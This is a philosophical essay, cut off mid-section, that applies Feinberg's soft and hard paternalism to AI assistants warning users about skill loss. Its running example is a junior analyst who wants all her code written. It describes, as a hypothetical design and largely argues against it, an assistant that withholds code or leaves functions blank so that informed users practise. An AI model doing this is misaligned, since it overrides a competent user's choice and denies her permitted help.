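# Soft paternalism, informed consent and warnings about skill loss from AI assistants

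## What is soft paternalism, and what has it to do with asking an AI for help?

Paternalism is interfering with a person, against their wishes, for their own good. Examples include a government making motorcyclists wear helmets or forbidding swimming at a beach without a lifeguard, and a doctor keeping a grave diagnosis from a patient. A university department may also be paternalistic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives the example of philosophers who require a student to take courses in logic. The word comes from the Latin *pater*, father. According to Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, it came into use in the late nineteenth century, mostly for the more or less calculated kindness of kings, factory owners and slaveholders towards the people under them. Moral philosophers still use it for benevolent restraint, but it no longer implies a hierarchy.

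Few people object to all paternalism. A diner about to season her eggs with arsenic, thinking it is salt, would thank whoever knocked the jar from her hand. A smoker who has read the medical evidence and smokes anyway, by contrast, knows the risk. Joel Feinberg (1986) built a theory on this difference in *Harm to Self*. A choice is voluntary to the degree that it is the person's own, free of ignorance, coercion and impaired judgement. *Soft paternalism* permits interference with a self-harming choice only when the choice is not sufficiently voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* also permits interference with sufficiently voluntary choices, for the chooser's own good.

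Feinberg, an American philosopher, had drugs, suicide and motorcycle helmets in mind. The same distinction now matters to anyone who designs or uses an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that takes requests in ordinary language and returns essays, translations or code. People who pass their work to an assistant can lose the skills they stop using, and beginners may never learn them. May the assistant do something about this before it complies, and if so, how far can it go before it is running the user's life for her?

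### The man on the bridge

Writers on soft paternalism often return to a case from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force on an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is never reason enough. He then imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill thought that a public officer, or anyone else, could seize the man and turn him back. This would not really infringe the man's liberty, he argued, because liberty is doing what one wishes, and the man does not wish to fall into the water.

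The officer doesn't know for certain what the man wants. The man may want to die, or may have an errand on the far bank that is worth the risk to him. Feinberg says the officer acts on a presumption. People very rarely walk onto a rotten bridge on purpose and more often do so by mistake, so the officer owes it to the man to assume a mistake until he learns otherwise. This justifies stopping the man to warn him about the timbers, but if he still wants to cross, the officer should let him.

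Feinberg allows the officer to find out only "whether the choice really is his", not whether it is wise. Suppose the man says he wants to photograph a heron from the middle of the bridge. That is a terrible reason to risk his life, but the officer must let him go if he knows about the timbers and is in his right mind. Feinberg notes that a bad reason can even help the person who gives it, because it makes a baffling choice understandable as a choice.

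The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a variant in which the man speaks only Japanese and nobody at the bridge can warn him of the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him until it is clear whether he knows about it, while a hard paternalist would, at least sometimes, keep holding him after that.

A harder case is the man who reads the warning sign, hears the officer shout, declares it all a lie and walks on. Richard Arneson, a philosopher whom Feinberg answers at length, thought that after a plain sign the mistake is the man's own and he may be left to suffer for it. Feinberg disagrees, because the man believes the bridge is sound and so has still not chosen to fall. But Feinberg limits this argument to cases where the danger is close to certain, and that limit matters a good deal for skill loss. Where there is only expert opinion, he would let a dissenter, such as a maverick biochemist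 who trusts his own experiments on a drug over those of the government's laboratory, act on his own view.

### Feinberg's two definitions

Feinberg stated the soft view twice, fifteen years apart. He wrote in "Legal Paternalism" (1971), which he reprinted in *Social Philosophy*, that the state may prevent "self-regarding harmful conduct" (conduct that harms the person doing it) only when the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is voluntary. He did not yet use the words "soft" and "hard". He called this doctrine paternalism "so weak and innocuous" that even Mill could accept it, and he called the opposing view strong paternalism.

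The 1986 book uses the names that lasted, soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism gives the state the right to prevent such conduct "when but only when" it is substantially nonvoluntary, or "when temporary intervention is necessary ...". Hard paternalism accepts, as a reason for criminal legislation, the need to protect competent adults from "the harmful consequences even of their fully voluntary choices and undertakings", whether they like it or not. The soft view is almost the same in both texts, but "only when" has become "when but only when", which makes explicit that the doctrine permits intervention as well as limiting it.

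The older terms "weak" and "strong" paternalism can confuse readers because they are used in two ways. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* still uses them as Feinberg did in 1971. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a weak paternalist corrects only the means people choose to reach their own ends, while a strong one is prepared to correct the ends.

One of Feinberg's dialogues shows where his two kinds of paternalist disagree. Mr. Roe asks Dr. Doe for a drug, and the doctor refuses because it is very likely to harm Roe. Roe replies that he doesn't care, because the pleasure will be worth it and he is willing to accept the harm. In 1971 Feinberg thought this perhaps the most troublesome case of all. By 1986 he found it easier than the related cases, and he called it the litmus test for telling the paternalist from the liberal. Roe has the facts and has weighed them in his own way.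 If no one else's interests are directly at stake, and the drug does its harm slowly, as nicotine does, a soft paternalist has no remaining objection to his choice.

All this depends on whether a choice is voluntary, which is a matter of degree. *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, a chapter that begins by criticising Feinberg's account, concludes in its abstract that most opponents of paternalism need the distinction between the two kinds and that it is "surprisingly difficult to draw". The bridge and arsenic cases are easy because the person knows nothing of the danger and would die quickly, which is almost never the situation when someone asks an AI assistant for help.

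### Skills, and the analyst who wants her code written

Three terms describe what may happen to a person who relies on an assistant. *Cognitive offloading* is moving mental work onto an outside aid, such as writing a shopping list or using a calculator to split a bill. Most of it does little or no harm. *Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of practice. For example, a translator who once drafted letters in French lets software draft them for ten years, then finds that she struggles with the subjunctive. *Failure to acquire a skill* is never learning it in the first place, like a trainee in the same office who has had the software since her first day and never learned the subjunctive. The trainee is also less likely to notice the problem because, unlike the older translator, she can't remember being able to do without the software.

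Suppose a junior analyst is some months into her first job at an insurance company. She can write short programs that clean up a spreadsheet, but she can't yet manage longer ones or work out why they break. With a report due, she tells her AI assistant that from now on she wants it to write all her code. She has made a *reliance choice*, a decision to have an AI do work that she could do or learn to do herself. She may get worse at writing short programs, and she may never learn to debug long ones, a skill she would probably have picked up this year by struggling with them.

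Like the man on the bridge, she may be about to do something that is bad for her without knowing it. But the two cases are less alike than they seem, and the differences affect what an assistant may do.

Mill's officer uses force because there is no time to give a warning. An AI assistant can explain the danger to the user in a sentence or two, so Mill's argument, as he wrote it, supports warning her but not anything more forceful.

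The presumption is also less reliable here. Hardly anyone wants to fall into a river, but plenty of people gladly hand over a chore knowing they will get worse at it. Feinberg himself thought there were few reliable presumptions beyond those about psychiatric illness and the typical mistakes of ordinary people. Where there is none, he says, the size of the risk and the gravity or irrevocability of the harm must justify stopping someone to inquire. Losing programming skill is a real setback for an analyst, but it is much less grave than death, and she can usually relearn.

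No one knows whether this analyst will lose any skill, either. If she hears the warning and doesn't believe it, she is much more like the dissenting biochemist than the man who thinks the sign is a plot, and by Feinberg's standard she is free to act on her own view.

Before complying, an assistant built on soft paternalist lines would run a *reliance check*, a step that tests whether her choice is informed and voluntary. It might tell her that people who stop writing code tend to get worse at it, and ask whether she wants to learn to program through this job. If she had not thought about it, and remembers that her promotion depends on a programming test in the spring, she may well change her request. If she is instead moving to a client-facing role in the summer and only wants the reports finished, the assistant writes all of the code as well as it can.

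A hard paternalist assistant would get the same second answer and still return hints, or leave the difficult function blank for her to fill in, on the ground that she will be better off if she can program. An onlooker could not tell it from the soft paternalist assistant during the first exchange, because both pause and mention the risk. They differ only after she replies, when the soft paternalist assistant accepts her decision and the hard paternalist one overrides it.

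A third design, the simplest, is to write the code without comment. It corresponds to what Feinberg calls hard anti-paternalism, the refusal to interfere with a dangerous choice even for long enough to learn how voluntary it is. Feinberg quickly dismisses that position, and he is surely right to in the case of the bridge. But it is a serious option for a request to write some code, because a mistake there matters much less.

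### Is a warning paternalism at all?

A reader of Feinberg might object that a theory of criminal prohibition is the wrong way to judge a message on a screen. Feinberg was asking what a legislature may make a crime, and nobody proposes to imprison the analyst. A *skill-loss warning* is a statement to the user that relying on the assistant may weaken a skill or prevent her from learning it. It doesn't forbid her to do anything.

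Part of this objection is correct. Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, points out that Feinberg's target was narrow. Feinberg accepted that a government could tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, which is a paternalistic aim, and Arneson finds no position in his work on whether private people may act on such aims towards one another. *Harm to Self* therefore does not settle how a chatbot should behave.

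The ideas behind the theory also apply beyond the state, though. Mill's bridge example allows "anyone else", not just the state, to seize the man. Arneson observes that the right to run one's own life, on which Feinberg rests his view, also constrains individuals. It would forbid a man to restrain his suicidal brother by force, even if the benefits outweighed the costs. Feinberg also accepts that paternalism can be private and need not involve coercion. He borrows the case of a doctor who tells a dying mother that her son is doing well, knowing that the son has just been killed while escaping from prison. The doctor doesn't force her to do anything, but does decide on her behalf what she is better off believing.

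An assistant can be paternalistic even though it is not a government, but most of the philosophers think that a warning that only informs is not paternalistic. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin sets aside laws that make lenders and advertisers tell the truth. People attack such laws as paternalistic, he says, but the laws only supply information that a rational person would want, and it would be a stretch to say that a borrower has lost the liberty to borrow without knowing the interest rate. For smokers who do not know the facts, he calls for education and posted warnings. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he holds that a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy.

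The main dissent comes from the literature on "nudges", changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything or altering the price much. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* counts a warning as an "educative nudge", and he and the economist Richard Thaler have long called their programme of nudging "libertarian paternalism". The encyclopedia replies that the definition has become so wide that "benevolence" could replace "paternalism" with no important loss. That seems right, because if telling somebody a relevant truth for her own good is paternalism, most friendship is paternalistic too, and the word no longer identifies anything to worry about.

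Feinberg goes further and denies that even the officer at the bridge is a paternalist. He says soft paternalism is "really no kind of paternalism at all", and he would have preferred to call it "soft anti-paternalism" but thought it was too late to change the name. His argument, taken in part from the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, is that someone who walks onto a rotten bridge in ignorance needs protection from something other than his own will. He has not chosen to fall, so stopping him does not overrule him.

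Arneson finds this argument attractive but too quick. A person can be impetuous by character and proud of it. If someone stops him in the middle of a hasty, ill-considered decision, he may object that it is his life and no one else's, and he will have a point, even if the decision was not very voluntary. Arneson adds that nations keep their sovereignty even when they govern themselves on the basis of delusions, and asks why people should not keep theirs. On this view, soft paternalists do interfere with people and must justify the interference with more than a definition. An everyday example is an analyst who likes to decide fast and resents a questionnaire from her software.

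The label "not really paternalism" cannot cover everything an assistant might do, because besides giving a warning, it can delay its help, withhold part of it or attach conditions to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes that one party acts paternalistically towards another when it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, does so without consent, and does so only because it believes that the other will be better off. A warning added to finished code does not meet the first condition. The assistant may meet it by sending back a skeleton with the hard parts missing, or by making the user attempt each program before it will look at it. The encyclopedia's short list of clear cases of interference includes "imposing requirements or conditions", alongside lying and the threat of bodily compulsion. Grill, writing about schemes that attach costs to the options their designers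 disfavour, sees no clear distinction between imposing a cost and preventing the choice.

The other two conditions are not always met. If the analyst has switched on a tutoring mode, she has consented to the assistant leaving parts out. If her employer has set the assistant up that way because it needs staff who can check the code, it is acting in its own interest rather than hers, so the arrangement is not purely paternalistic, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

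A company that sells an assistant could reply that nobody is entitled to its help, so it doesn't interfere with a user by giving her less. The encyclopedia has an example that supports this reply. A father who doubts that one of his children can manage money leaves the inheritance to another, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. Since the first child had no legal claim to the money, it is hard to say that anyone has limited that child's liberty. Feinberg's dialogue doesn't settle whether giving less help is interference. On his theory, the state may not stop a willing doctor from helping Mr. Roe, but the theory doesn't require the doctor to help.

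The rejoinder is somewhat persuasive for a person who has never used the product, but much less so for one who has built her work around it. Grill describes two ways of understanding interference, as restricting a person's options or as substituting another's judgement for hers in a matter that is hers to decide. A general-purpose assistant that writes code for other users but withholds it from this one because she ought to practise substitutes a judgement for hers, even if she can take her request to a competitor. Her options may also shrink. In the analyst's first week, a refusal delays her by an afternoon. After two years, when she can no longer write the program herself and her employer has set her workload on the assumption that she has the assistant, the same refusal stops her from doing her job. The more skill she has lost, the more a withheld answer works like a prohibition, so a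 hard paternalist policy would most restrict the people it is meant to help.

Delay and conditions are therefore interference, and they need the justification that Feinberg gives for holding the man at the bridge. The interference he accepts is not always gentle. He rejects a ban on smoking for the smoker's own good, yet he would have the state confront smokers with the medical facts at every turn, including the gory details. An assistant that copied this would warn the analyst every time she asked for a program. He also prefers education and licensing to a helmet law imposed for the rider's own sake, and would let the state require applicants for a motorcycle licence to watch films of collisions and hospital wards and then pass a written examination. Lung cancer and fatal head injuries are much graver harms than skill loss, so a check on the choice to rely on an assistant would have to be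 far lighter to be proportionate. But the examination shows what kind of condition a soft paternalist can accept, because it tests whether the applicant understands what riding without a helmet may do to her and, once she passes, leaves the choice to her. An assistant could similarly ask the analyst whether she understands what she may lose, but requiring her to prove she can program before it writes the program would go beyond soft paternalism.

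## How voluntary must a choice to rely on AI be?

*Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons* (Grill 2010) lists Feinberg's conditions for a perfectly voluntary choice. The person is competent, nobody coerces or subtly manipulates her, she is not ignorant or mistaken about anything relevant, and nothing distorts her judgement, such as excitement, strong emotion or time pressure. Arneson, summarising the same theory, adds that she must reason correctly and think the matter over carefully. Hardly any choice, even an everyday one, meets all these conditions, so Feinberg asks only that a choice be "voluntary enough". How much is enough depends on what the person stands to lose.

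### The analyst's choice, factor by factor

A junior analyst with a report due tells her AI assistant to write all her code from now on. If her choice isn't fully voluntary, the most likely reason is ignorance. She may not know that her programming will get worse, or that her promotion depends on a programming test. Even if she knows both, she may have little idea what she is giving up, because she has never debugged a long program and doesn't know what it is like to be good at programming. A warning can give her facts but not that experience. But people who decide not to learn the violin lack the experience of playing it well, and if that made their choice involuntary, nobody could voluntarily decline to learn anything. Ignorance should therefore count against the analyst's choice only if she is missing a fact that someone could tell her and that might change her mind.

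Coercion is harder to judge. Nobody is threatening the analyst, but her manager may have set deadlines that assume everyone uses the assistant, so working without it would mean a late report and a poor review. This probably isn't duress, since most jobs involve similar demands. Even if it is, an assistant that withheld the code would remove her easiest way of meeting the deadlines without changing them. In an example from Grill, a driver voluntarily picks one of two dangerous routes to work, but this doesn't excuse the city's planners for leaving it dangerous. Similarly, the analyst's willing use of the assistant doesn't excuse her manager from setting aside an hour a week for practice.

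Time pressure is on Feinberg's list, and it affects the two halves of her request differently. It is sensible to want a program written at nine in the evening when the report is due in the morning. The "from now on" part is not urgent, and a tired person with a deadline is badly placed to decide it. An assistant could write the program at once and raise the standing instruction another day. Feinberg allows this sort of temporary intervention, and it would not delay her work.

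The most likely source of subtle manipulation is the company that makes the assistant. Suppose the assistant ends every answer by offering to take over the next step, because the company earns more when people use it more. If the analyst came to rely on it through many such offers, her choice is somewhat less voluntary. Adding a warning about skill loss while keeping the offers would be an odd remedy, and the company should start by removing them.

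Immaturity doesn't apply to the analyst, who is new to programming but used to making decisions about her working life. It does apply to schoolchildren, and Grill finds a weakness in how Feinberg's theory treats them. Young teenagers can run their own lives to some extent and care about doing so, yet the theory strongly protects choices above the line and gives no particular protection to choices just below it. Grill argues that the legal age of majority cannot supply the line, because lawmakers need some moral principle to set that age. A fourteen-year-old who wants an assistant to write all her essays may reasonably meet more resistance than the analyst does, but if Grill is right, her wishes should still count for something.

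The remaining factor is careful thought, and the analyst gave the decision perhaps ten seconds. People make most of their decisions at work that quickly, and a quick decision often expresses a view they have held for years. Haste is better evidence of a mistake when combined with something else, such as surprise at hearing about the programming test.

Feinberg combines all these factors into a single scale of voluntariness, but neither Grill nor Arneson reports a formula for adding them up. The analyst is slightly ignorant, pressured and tired, and someone has to judge whether these factors together mean the choice to rely on AI is not voluntary enough. Critics of the theory emphasize this need for judgment.

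### A bar that rises with the risk

The bar for "voluntary enough" is higher when the possible harm is graver, and higher again when the harm is irrevocable. A man with a bad hangover isn't fit to sign away his house, though he can choose his own breakfast. Feinberg's reason, which Grill quotes, is that the aim is to stop people from "suffering harm that they have not truly chosen to suffer", not to stop them from acting with low voluntariness.

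Let *v* be how voluntary a choice is and *r* the risk it carries, counting both the size of the harm and how hard it would be to undo. The choice must be voluntary to at least the level *t(r)*, which rises with *r*. If *v* is below *t(r)*, others may interfere for the person's own good. If *v* reaches *t(r)*, they may not, because her own good no longer counts as a reason to interfere. Grill calls this invalidation, meaning that the reason to protect her is excluded rather than outweighed by her liberty.

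He objects that this produces a sudden jump. Suppose, for illustration, that the reason to protect someone has a weight of 10 and the reason to leave her alone has a weight of 4. Just below the bar, the case for interfering wins by 6. Just above it, the reason to protect her no longer counts, and the case against interfering wins by 4. If she learns one more small fact, a clearly justified act can become a clearly unjustified one. Grill's example is a suicide, where the weights are enormous and the jump is very hard to accept. In the analyst's case both weights are small, and putting her on the wrong side of the bar means either asking a needless question or leaving out a useful one.

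Grill recommends that anti-paternalists replace the cutoff for voluntariness with a gradual scale, giving a person's own good less weight as her choice becomes more voluntary. He admits that this is more complicated, but an assistant could apply a version of it. It might give a few sentences of explanation to a user who seems not to have considered skill loss, half a sentence to one who probably has, and nothing to one who has already said that she has.

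Skill loss is a fairly low risk because it is uncertain and usually reversible, so the choice of a competent adult who has a general idea of the danger will normally be voluntary enough. Failure to acquire a skill can be harder to fix. The analyst's first year may be the only one in which her colleagues expect her to make beginners' mistakes and have time to explain them. An assistant therefore has a reason to ask a trainee a question that it need not ask a programmer with twenty years' experience.

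How voluntary a choice must be may depend on more than its risk. Grill compares a carefully planned suicide with a five-player game of Russian roulette. The suicide is five times as risky, so Feinberg's standard would accept a much less voluntary choice to play roulette. Grill finds this absurd and thinks the value of the liberty at stake should matter more. Two analysts might run the same risk of losing the same skill, one because she wants her evenings free to look after her father and the other because she has never thought about it. If only risk counted, their choices would have to meet the same standard of voluntariness. It seems right to trouble the first analyst less, although an assistant will often lack the information to tell them apart.

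### Four thousand small requests

All this assumes that there is one choice to assess. Suppose instead that the analyst asks for code twenty times on each of 220 working days, or 4,400 times a year. Each request takes away only a few minutes of practice. The risk is negligible, so the sliding standard requires almost no understanding of it, and she meets the standard every time. After three years and 13,200 requests, she may be unable to write a program that she could write in her first month. If she had been offered that outcome as a single choice, the standard would have required a reasonably well-informed decision, but she was never offered it that way. An assistant could avoid this problem by treating every request as though it carried the risk of the whole habit, but it would then interrupt her 4,400 times a year.

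Consent makes more sense if it applies to the habit. Arneson gives a similar example of young adults who take up smoking because it suits their idea of themselves. They know that older smokers tend to regret having started. They choose the habit, not just a cigarette, and if they choose it voluntarily enough, Feinberg's theory gives nobody grounds to save their older selves from it. The present self is the rightful caretaker of the future one and may decide whether to save for old age. Arneson adds that a debt contract remains valid even if the borrower later thinks it unwise.

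If that is correct, an analyst who understood what she was doing when she said "from now on" has consented to the later requests too, and the assistant need not raise the matter again, even at the two-thousandth. Predicted regret is not a ground for overruling her either, because voluntariness, as Arneson explains it, concerns the quality of her choice when she makes it. If a company found that most of its long-standing users wished they had practised more, it could tell new users, who might well want to know. But it would not be justified in withholding code from an informed user on the ground that she would thank the company in ten years.

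A colleague at the next desk is a harder case, because he never said "from now on". He asked the AI for one program in January when he had a cold, another in February when he was busy, and by the autumn he was asking for all of them. A man who skips the gym every evening for a year can't complain that he never chose to be unfit, because adults know that small things add up and he gets out of breath on the stairs. The colleague also knows that small things add up, but he sees no sign that anything is going wrong, since his reports keep arriving on time and may look better than they used to. Each time, he only considered whether writing that one program was worth an evening. If the aim is to prevent harm that people have not truly chosen, there is a good case for showing him the pattern once, after a month or so, and asking whether he wants it to continue.

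It is better to ask a programmer early whether he wants to rely on AI, while he can still write the code himself. After some years of relying on it he no longer can, and his agreement to carry on is then poor evidence of what he would have chosen at the start. It is reasonable to ask again if his situation changes, for instance if he moves to a job checking other people's code. Any such check reduces his privacy, since an assistant can notice a habit only by keeping a record of what he no longer does for himself.

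### Which skills are worth a question

An assistant that asked users about every skill, including spelling, long division and writing polite emails, would soon drive them away, so somebody has to rank skills by importance. Feinberg's view of what is good for a person offers a way to rank them. As Arneson describes it, a person's ultimate interest depends on what she wants for its own sake. If she wants above all to count the blades of grass on courthouse lawns, then that is her good. But she also needs certain things for almost any plan of life, and Feinberg calls these welfare interests. They include health, mental acuity, adequate food and shelter, some property, and security from attack and fraud. Strictly speaking, she has a welfare interest only in a minimum of each.

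A few skills likewise serve almost any plan of life, such as reading a contract well enough to know what one is signing, noticing that a total can't be right, following an argument, and making up one's own mind. These might be called fundamental skills. Programming is useful, but it isn't one of them. If the analyst can no longer write code, she has given up one means of pursuing her goals, but she still decides what the program is for, whether she wants the job and how she would rather spend her time.

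Someone who asks an assistant which job to take, which friends to trust and what to think about right and wrong may eventually stop forming views of her own. She would then have lost control over her values, and with it the independent judgement that consent requires. A reliance check only works on a person who can still weigh what she hears, so there would be little point in asking her whether she accepted the loss. This is a strong reason to take more care over such requests than over programming ones, and it doesn't depend on the designer's opinion that ethics is nobler.

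Losing the ability to program would harm some people. The analyst may need it for her promotion or be proud of it. If her good depends on what she wants, an assistant would have to ask her how much programming matters to her, though it can safely presume that she wants to keep understanding what she signs. An assistant designed on the view that programming is worthwhile for everyone, whatever they want, would rest on an objective theory of the good. Arneson, who is sympathetic to such theories, says that hard paternalism naturally goes with them.

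The idea that some skills "support autonomy" can also be applied too broadly. According to Grill, many anti-paternalists, including Gerald Dworkin and John Kleinig, make an exception for paternalism that protects the person's own autonomy. He replies that almost any harm reduces autonomy to some extent. Every skill gives its owner more options, so by that measure even getting worse at spelling would count as a loss of autonomy, and the exception would cover every skill.

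Feinberg did not accept the exception. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, cites passages in which Feinberg treats a person's future options as one part of her good, like her health or her wealth. Protecting those options gives others no more right to override her present choice than protecting her health does. On this view, the importance of a skill can justify asking her more carefully whether she wants to rely on AI, but never refusing to let her.

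### Can the bar rise until nobody clears it?

Several philosophers suspect that Feinberg's sliding standard readmits the hard paternalism that he meant to exclude. Set out in steps, the charge is this:

1. No actual choice is perfectly voluntary, so an observer can find some defect in any of them.
2. The graver the harm, the fewer defects a choice may have before others may interfere.
3. Somebody other than the chooser judges how grave the harm is.
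4. People who think a choice foolish tend to think its consequences grave, and will set the bar accordingly.
5. They can therefore override any choice that they think foolish, and say that it was not voluntary enough.

An assistant's designer who believed that everybody ought to program could follow these steps to overrule users without admitting it. He would describe skill loss as the ruin of a career and require users to show that they understood the research on it. They would then have to wait a week and, if they still wanted the code, try a month without it.

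Feinberg accepts the first two premises. Grill gives the fullest account of how the third and fourth operate. He says that on Feinberg's theory, a person's own good helps to determine which of her choices count as voluntary, and "in this roundabout way" it can override her liberty. Grill calls this a compromise with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, and a very reasonable move for an anti-paternalist. But he objects that it doesn't go far enough, because someone calm, intelligent and well informed can still make one small miscalculation about a bridge and die. This objection is much weaker when the worst outcome is forgetting a programming language.

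Feinberg held that hard paternalism is unnecessary because soft paternalism can justify every reasonable restriction. Pope (2005), in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, answers that this seems to work only because Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. Pope wants lawmakers to state paternalistic reasons openly so that other people can criticise them.

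Arneson discusses a case that shows what such stretching might look like. Many people approve of a law that makes walkers wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Feinberg defends it on the ground that some walkers would otherwise wear brown without thinking, so their choice would not be voluntary. In his view, the law exists to protect them, and restricting walkers who would knowingly take the risk is only a by-product. Feinberg also mentions hospital bills and the hunters' distress. Arneson then imagines that every walker knows the danger, compulsory insurance pays the bills and the hunters feel no guilt. He still finds the law obviously sensible, which suggests that the real reason for it was the walkers' own safety.

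Feinberg's defence is weaker for the maker of an AI assistant than for the legislature in the woods example. The maker might use it to justify withholding finished programs from everybody because some users have not thought about their skills, and call the effect on the others a by-product. Arneson grants that laws have to be coarse-grained if officials are to administer them, and no legislature can interview each walker. But an assistant already talks to each of its users and can ask whether they have thought about their skills.

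Unlike Feinberg, Pope thinks that hard paternalism is sometimes right, and he proposes seven conditions that are together necessary and sufficient. The restriction must protect the person from significant harm. Her interest in the restricted conduct must be weak or irrational. No morally preferable and less restrictive alternative may be available. The restriction must be very likely to work, prevent more harm than it causes, and restrict her no more than necessary. Finally, there must be strong evidence that the other six conditions hold. Withholding code from an informed analyst fails at least two of these conditions, because a warning is available and restricts her less, and the refusal is not very likely to work when she can take the same request to a competitor. So even if Pope is right that some soft paternalists are actually hard paternalists, it doesn't follow that an assistant may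 refuse her.

Pope also reports that Feinberg conceded in the final volume of his treatise, published in 1988, that a person's own good is always a relevant reason for restricting her, though a very slight one that is rarely, if ever, enough. Pope calls this a recantation, while Feinberg called it a trivial concession with no obvious bearing on any practical question. Feinberg seems to be right in the case of skill loss, because if protecting people from injury is too slight a reason for a helmet law, protecting their skills is too slight a reason to refuse to write them a spreadsheet macro.

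Arneson, who once tried to defend something close to hard anti-paternalism, objects to the importance of the line more than to the way Feinberg draws it. Depending on luck, someone can live a splendid life without ever choosing very voluntarily, or make thoroughly voluntary choices that all end in disaster. Arneson therefore considers voluntary choice a useful tool that we should sometimes put aside, and thinks it a mistake to make "a fetish" of it. But he also notes that setting the standard of voluntariness very high would trivialise soft paternalism as an account of self-determination. Feinberg knew this, and it counts against the fifth step of the charge. A standard that no one can meet protects no one's choices, so a designer who sets one has abandoned soft paternalism while claiming to apply it.

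Shafer-Landau (2005) is a less confident doubter than Arneson. In *Liberalism and Paternalism*, he calls Feinberg's case against paternalism the most thorough that any liberal philosopher has produced. It once convinced him, but he is now "less sure". This makes him uneasy because he has strong liberal instincts and would like to be able to justify them.

In *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, Jason Hanna argues that ignorance makes no difference to whether others may intervene in a person's choice. If they may stop an ill-informed choice, they may stop a similar informed one, provided that stopping it would do as much good. One of his arguments concerns people who are to blame for what they don't know. Suppose the analyst's assistant offers her a two-line explanation of skill loss and she closes it unread. If her ignorance still makes her choice involuntary, others may go on interfering with people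 who have refused to listen, which is more than most anti-paternalists want to permit. If it doesn't, others may have to stand by while a careless person puts herself in serious danger, which permits too little intervention. Hanna also argues that voluntarily taking a risk is different from voluntarily bringing about the harm. A smoker who knows the odds has accepted a chance of cancer, but he has no more chosen cancer than an uninformed smoker has.

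The proviso matters a great deal for assistants. Telling the analyst that unused skills fade may help her, but only if she didn't already know it, so Hanna's principle gives no reason to repeat the warning to informed users. Withholding the code would improve her programming equally whether she knew or not, because she would get the same practice. His argument is therefore no objection to warning only the uninformed, but a designer who would refuse to write the program for an uninformed user needs to explain why an informed one should get it. The simplest answer is to refuse neither. Little is lost by leaving the analyst alone about the explanation she closed unread when the harm is modest and she can open it again tomorrow.

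### More evidence, but no veto

The best reply to the charge is that greater risk calls for better evidence that a choice is voluntary, but does not give anyone a right to overrule that choice. A bank clerk asks for more identification when a customer withdraws her life savings than when she withdraws twenty pounds. He wants to be sure that the account is hers and that nobody is threatening her. Once he is sure, he hands over the money, even if he thinks she will waste it. Similarly, an assistant might write a single macro without asking anything, but ask one question about a standing instruction to write all of someone's code. It might ask two or three if she proposed to let it make her moral decisions.

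This reply shows that the fifth step of the argument does not follow from the fourth. A designer who exaggerates the harm can ask a user for more evidence, but only of particular facts, such as whether she knows the danger and whether anyone is forcing her, and she can supply it. He is being honest if someone whose choice he considers foolish could still pass his check. A user can confirm that she realises her programming may get worse and then go ahead, but if she has to give a good reason for not wanting to program, only people who agree with the designer will pass.

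The reply departs somewhat from Feinberg, at least as Grill and Arneson describe him. In their accounts, a higher risk raises both how voluntary a choice must be and how much proof of that is needed. For example, a person might know the facts, be sober and under no pressure, and decide in three seconds because she always decides that quickly. The evidence about her is complete, and it shows a choice of middling voluntariness. If a higher risk raises only the demand for evidence, others must let her proceed whatever the danger. If it also raises the required degree of voluntariness, they may stop her from doing something deadly. For skill loss, the two versions rarely lead to different conclusions, because both require only a low degree of voluntariness.

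Critics can answer that some doubt always remains. When the harm is death, even a faint suspicion that someone has misunderstood might justify detaining her for a long time. That objection is fair when someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge, but a user can usually correct a mistaken choice to rely on AI, so there is much less reason to keep asking after a clear answer.

The third premise still holds. Somebody has to judge how bad it is to lose a skill before deciding how much to ask about it, and that is partly a judgement about what is good for the user. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, warns that writers who confuse the two kinds of paternalism end up applying the wrong tests to a policy. A company that asks its users about programming but not about spelling should say that it considers programming more important, so that they can disagree. There are also limits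 on what an assistant may do when a user fails a check. *Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* describes a general liberal rule that the state may use only the least intrusive feasible measure and may not sacrifice too much of other values. By that standard, an assistant should tell the user what she doesn't know and then write the code.

Arneson has one more objection, which better evidence of consent does not answer. Some people choose less well than others, often through no fault of their own. Soft paternalism protects everyone's voluntary choices, and those of bad choosers will tend to turn out worse. He suspects that it is "an ideology of the good choosers". Suppose an assistant asks two analysts whether they want to keep their programming skills. The well-organised one schedules an hour's practice. The disorganised one says, quite voluntarily, that she doesn't mind, and in three years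 she may be looking for work. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off has some reason to want the assistant to do more for her than ask. But she gives the same answer as someone who is happily leaving programming for good, and an assistant that refused to accept that answer from either would be wrong about one of them. It can at least make practice as easy to accept as to decline, for instance by offering to leave her one short function a week and to write it for her if she hasn't done so by Friday.

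## What would a truthful warning about skill loss say?

Before an assistant can warn a junior analyst about the skills she may lose by having it write all her code, its designers have to know what is true and how much of it she needs to hear. Doctors and judges have argued for decades about how much to tell patients, because a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without consent, and consent means little if the patient doesn't know what the operation may do to her. The evidence on how AI affects people's skills is much newer, and it is mixed.

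### What doctors have to tell their patients

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) sets out the five elements of informed consent that writers usually list. In medicine, the patient must be able to make the decision (competence), the doctor must tell her the relevant facts (disclosure), and she must take them in (understanding). Nobody else may control her choice (voluntariness), and she must actually give the doctor permission, which is more than failing to object (authorisation).

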